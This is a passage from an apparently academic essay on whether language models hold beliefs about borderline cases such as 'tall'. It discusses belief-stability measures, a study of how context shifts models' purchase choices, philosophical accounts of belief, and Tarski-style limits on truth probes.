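The definition of stability would have to change as well. Suppose a model treats "tall" as having one threshold, drawn from the usual curve. Its probability that a man of 180 cm is tall should then respond to other verdicts like this:

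| What the model takes as given | Probability that 180 cm is tall |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.69 |
| A man of 182 cm is tall | 0.82 |
| A man of 176 cm is not tall | 0.55 |
| A man of 181 cm is not tall | 0 |

These changes are correct, and the last is required. Yet graded belief stability would count a large enough fall as a sign of fragility, unless the model firmly disbelieved that a man of 181 cm is not tall. A model that ignored the other men would score better despite having a worse grasp of the word. Dies and colleagues warn against treating stability as a score to maximise, because revising a belief is sometimes right. For borderline cases, a better measure would compare each change with the change that a single threshold requires.

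### When earlier examples change the category

Shopping choices provide some evidence of how earlier text affects a loose classification. A jar of jam is not clearly a luxury or a staple, and the label someone applies may affect which jar they buy. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models choose between standard and premium versions of 100 products. Some prompts suggested pleasure, such as buying a treat, and others suggested practicality, such as replacing something that had run out. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the prompt suggested pleasure.

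In another experiment, the researchers put eight example purchases of other products before a neutral question. They left out what the buyer chose so that the model couldn't repeat a pattern of answers. On average, seven open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families chose the premium product 49% of the time when all eight examples suggested practicality, and 74% of the time when all eight suggested pleasure.

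Suggestions of pleasure or practicality had the most effect on products that were neither clearly practical, like dish soap, nor clearly for pleasure, like watercolour paints. These products resemble borderline cases, but the pattern alone is weak evidence of a special process, because almost any influence on a verdict will look largest in the middle. For example, lowering a threshold for "tall" from 178 to 176 cm raises the chance of "yes" from 50% to 69% for a man of 178 cm, but by only about a tenth of a percentage point for a man of 190 cm.

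Sun and colleagues have better evidence, because they also measured the effect in log-odds, which can still shift a lot when a probability is close to 0% or 100%. On this scale too, the suggestions had less effect when the model was more certain without them. That fits their explanation that context helps a model decide what kind of purchase is involved, and makes little difference when that is already clear.

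A contextualist could see these shifts as reasonable, since a shopper who has bought eight treats may well be in the mood for another. The study can't settle this, because its eight examples always suggested pleasure or practicality, and it had no irrelevant examples of the same length for comparison. The resemblance to people is also limited. According to the theory the researchers were testing, thinking of a purchase as a pleasure should make buyers less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. Both changes occurred in only 26% of combinations of model and suggestion, about what one would expect if their directions were random.

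Neither larger model size nor written reasoning reliably reduced the effect of context. Answers from GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash shifted more on average than those from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, so sensitivity to suggestions isn't confined to small models.

### What would count as a belief

Whether any of this shows that a model believes the man is tall depends on what a belief is. *Still no lie detector for LLMs* argues that whether language models can have beliefs is largely an empirical question. It rejects some critics' argument that a model can't have beliefs because it only predicts the next token. A training goal doesn't determine how a system achieves it, and tracking what is true may be a good way to predict text.

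Dispositional accounts treat belief as a tendency to act in certain ways. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) cites Robert Stalnaker's version, in which believing that P means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if P and one's other beliefs were true. Interpretationism, a closely related view, attributes a belief to a system when doing so predicts its actions well enough. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* provides this kind of evidence, since one number predicted many of a capable model's answers.

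On these accounts, a model whose verdict changes may still have a belief. If a model answers "yes" 69% of the time when asked whether a 180 cm man is tall, rates "tall" as a fairly accurate description of him and predicts that most people would agree, a moderate degree of belief explains all three. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, uses a stricter standard and counts a model as having a belief only when its answers are consistent across related questions. Larger models meet this standard more often. A model that answers "yes" on one run and "no" on the next about a borderline man would fail it, although the model might be consistent about how tall he is compared with other men.

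Representational accounts require something inside the system that functions as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions, which a model can meet to varying degrees. The representation should be accurate where we expect the model to know the answer, coherent across related sentences, uniform across subjects, and in use, meaning that it helps determine the model's output. They prefer internal evidence partly because they think models' behaviour provides too little evidence. The later success in predicting 16 kinds of answer weakens that reason, but it doesn't make internal evidence redundant, because two quite different mechanisms could produce the same answers.

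Two of the conditions, accuracy and coherence, are problematic for borderline cases. Researchers can test accuracy only where the facts are settled, so they have to establish it on men of 150 and 200 cm and hope that the same representation operates for heights in between. Herrmann and Levinstein's definition of coherence includes obeying the laws of probability, but Field's account doesn't require this of beliefs about borderline cases.

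Contextualists have a different objection to the coherence requirement. Herrmann and Levinstein require a belief to stay the same when we rephrase a sentence without changing its meaning. If "tall" has different boundaries in two conversations, "he is tall" expresses a different claim in each, and a model can accept one and reject the other without any change in belief. A competent speaker's answers should therefore show some instability.

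This is right, but it could excuse any inconsistency if every change of verdict counted as a change of context. Researchers can prevent this by deciding in advance which changes are relevant. A new comparison class is relevant, and an earlier verdict on a neighbouring man arguably is too. Adding random characters is not relevant, and neither is swapping "yes or no" for "no or yes", which changed many small models' verdicts in the insurance study.

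### Can any probe capture truth?

Jansma argues in *Truth is not a direction* that no probe could be right about every sentence. One sentence it would get wrong is "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." If the probe scores the sentence as false, the sentence is true, and if the probe scores it as true, the sentence is false, so the probe is wrong either way. The argument follows Alfred Tarski's proof that a sufficiently expressive language can't contain its own complete definition of truth.

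Jansma also tested this with a small probe for the model Qwen3.5-4B, trained on 120 sentences, which correctly classified 94% of 36 new ones. Its scores for sentences like the one above varied widely, but it had no difficulty with "This sentence is written in English". The trial illustrates the argument but adds little to it, since the argument applies to any probe, linear or not, however well it performs on other sentences.

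One reply is to allow degrees of truth, as degree theorists do for "tall". If "This sentence is not true" is true to degree *x*, it should also be true to degree 1 − *x*, so *x* can be 0.5. Jansma points out that the paradox returns with "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5". No score fits this sentence, because any score below 0.5 makes it plainly true, which requires a score of 1, and any other score makes it plainly false, which requires a score of 0. Banning sharp claims about exact scores would avoid the problem, but English contains such claims.

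Adding a "neither" label doesn't help either. If the probe labels the sentence "The probe does not label this sentence true" as "neither", the sentence is true and the label is wrong.

A more modest reply is that a probe can be useful without judging sentences about itself. Jansma accepts that probes remain useful, and compares them with mathematics, which has continued to work well despite Tarski's result. The paradox comes from self-reference, and "a man of 180 cm is tall" contains none. The argument therefore wouldn't apply to a probe restricted to sentences about men's heights, though its maker would still have to decide the right score for a man of 180 cm.
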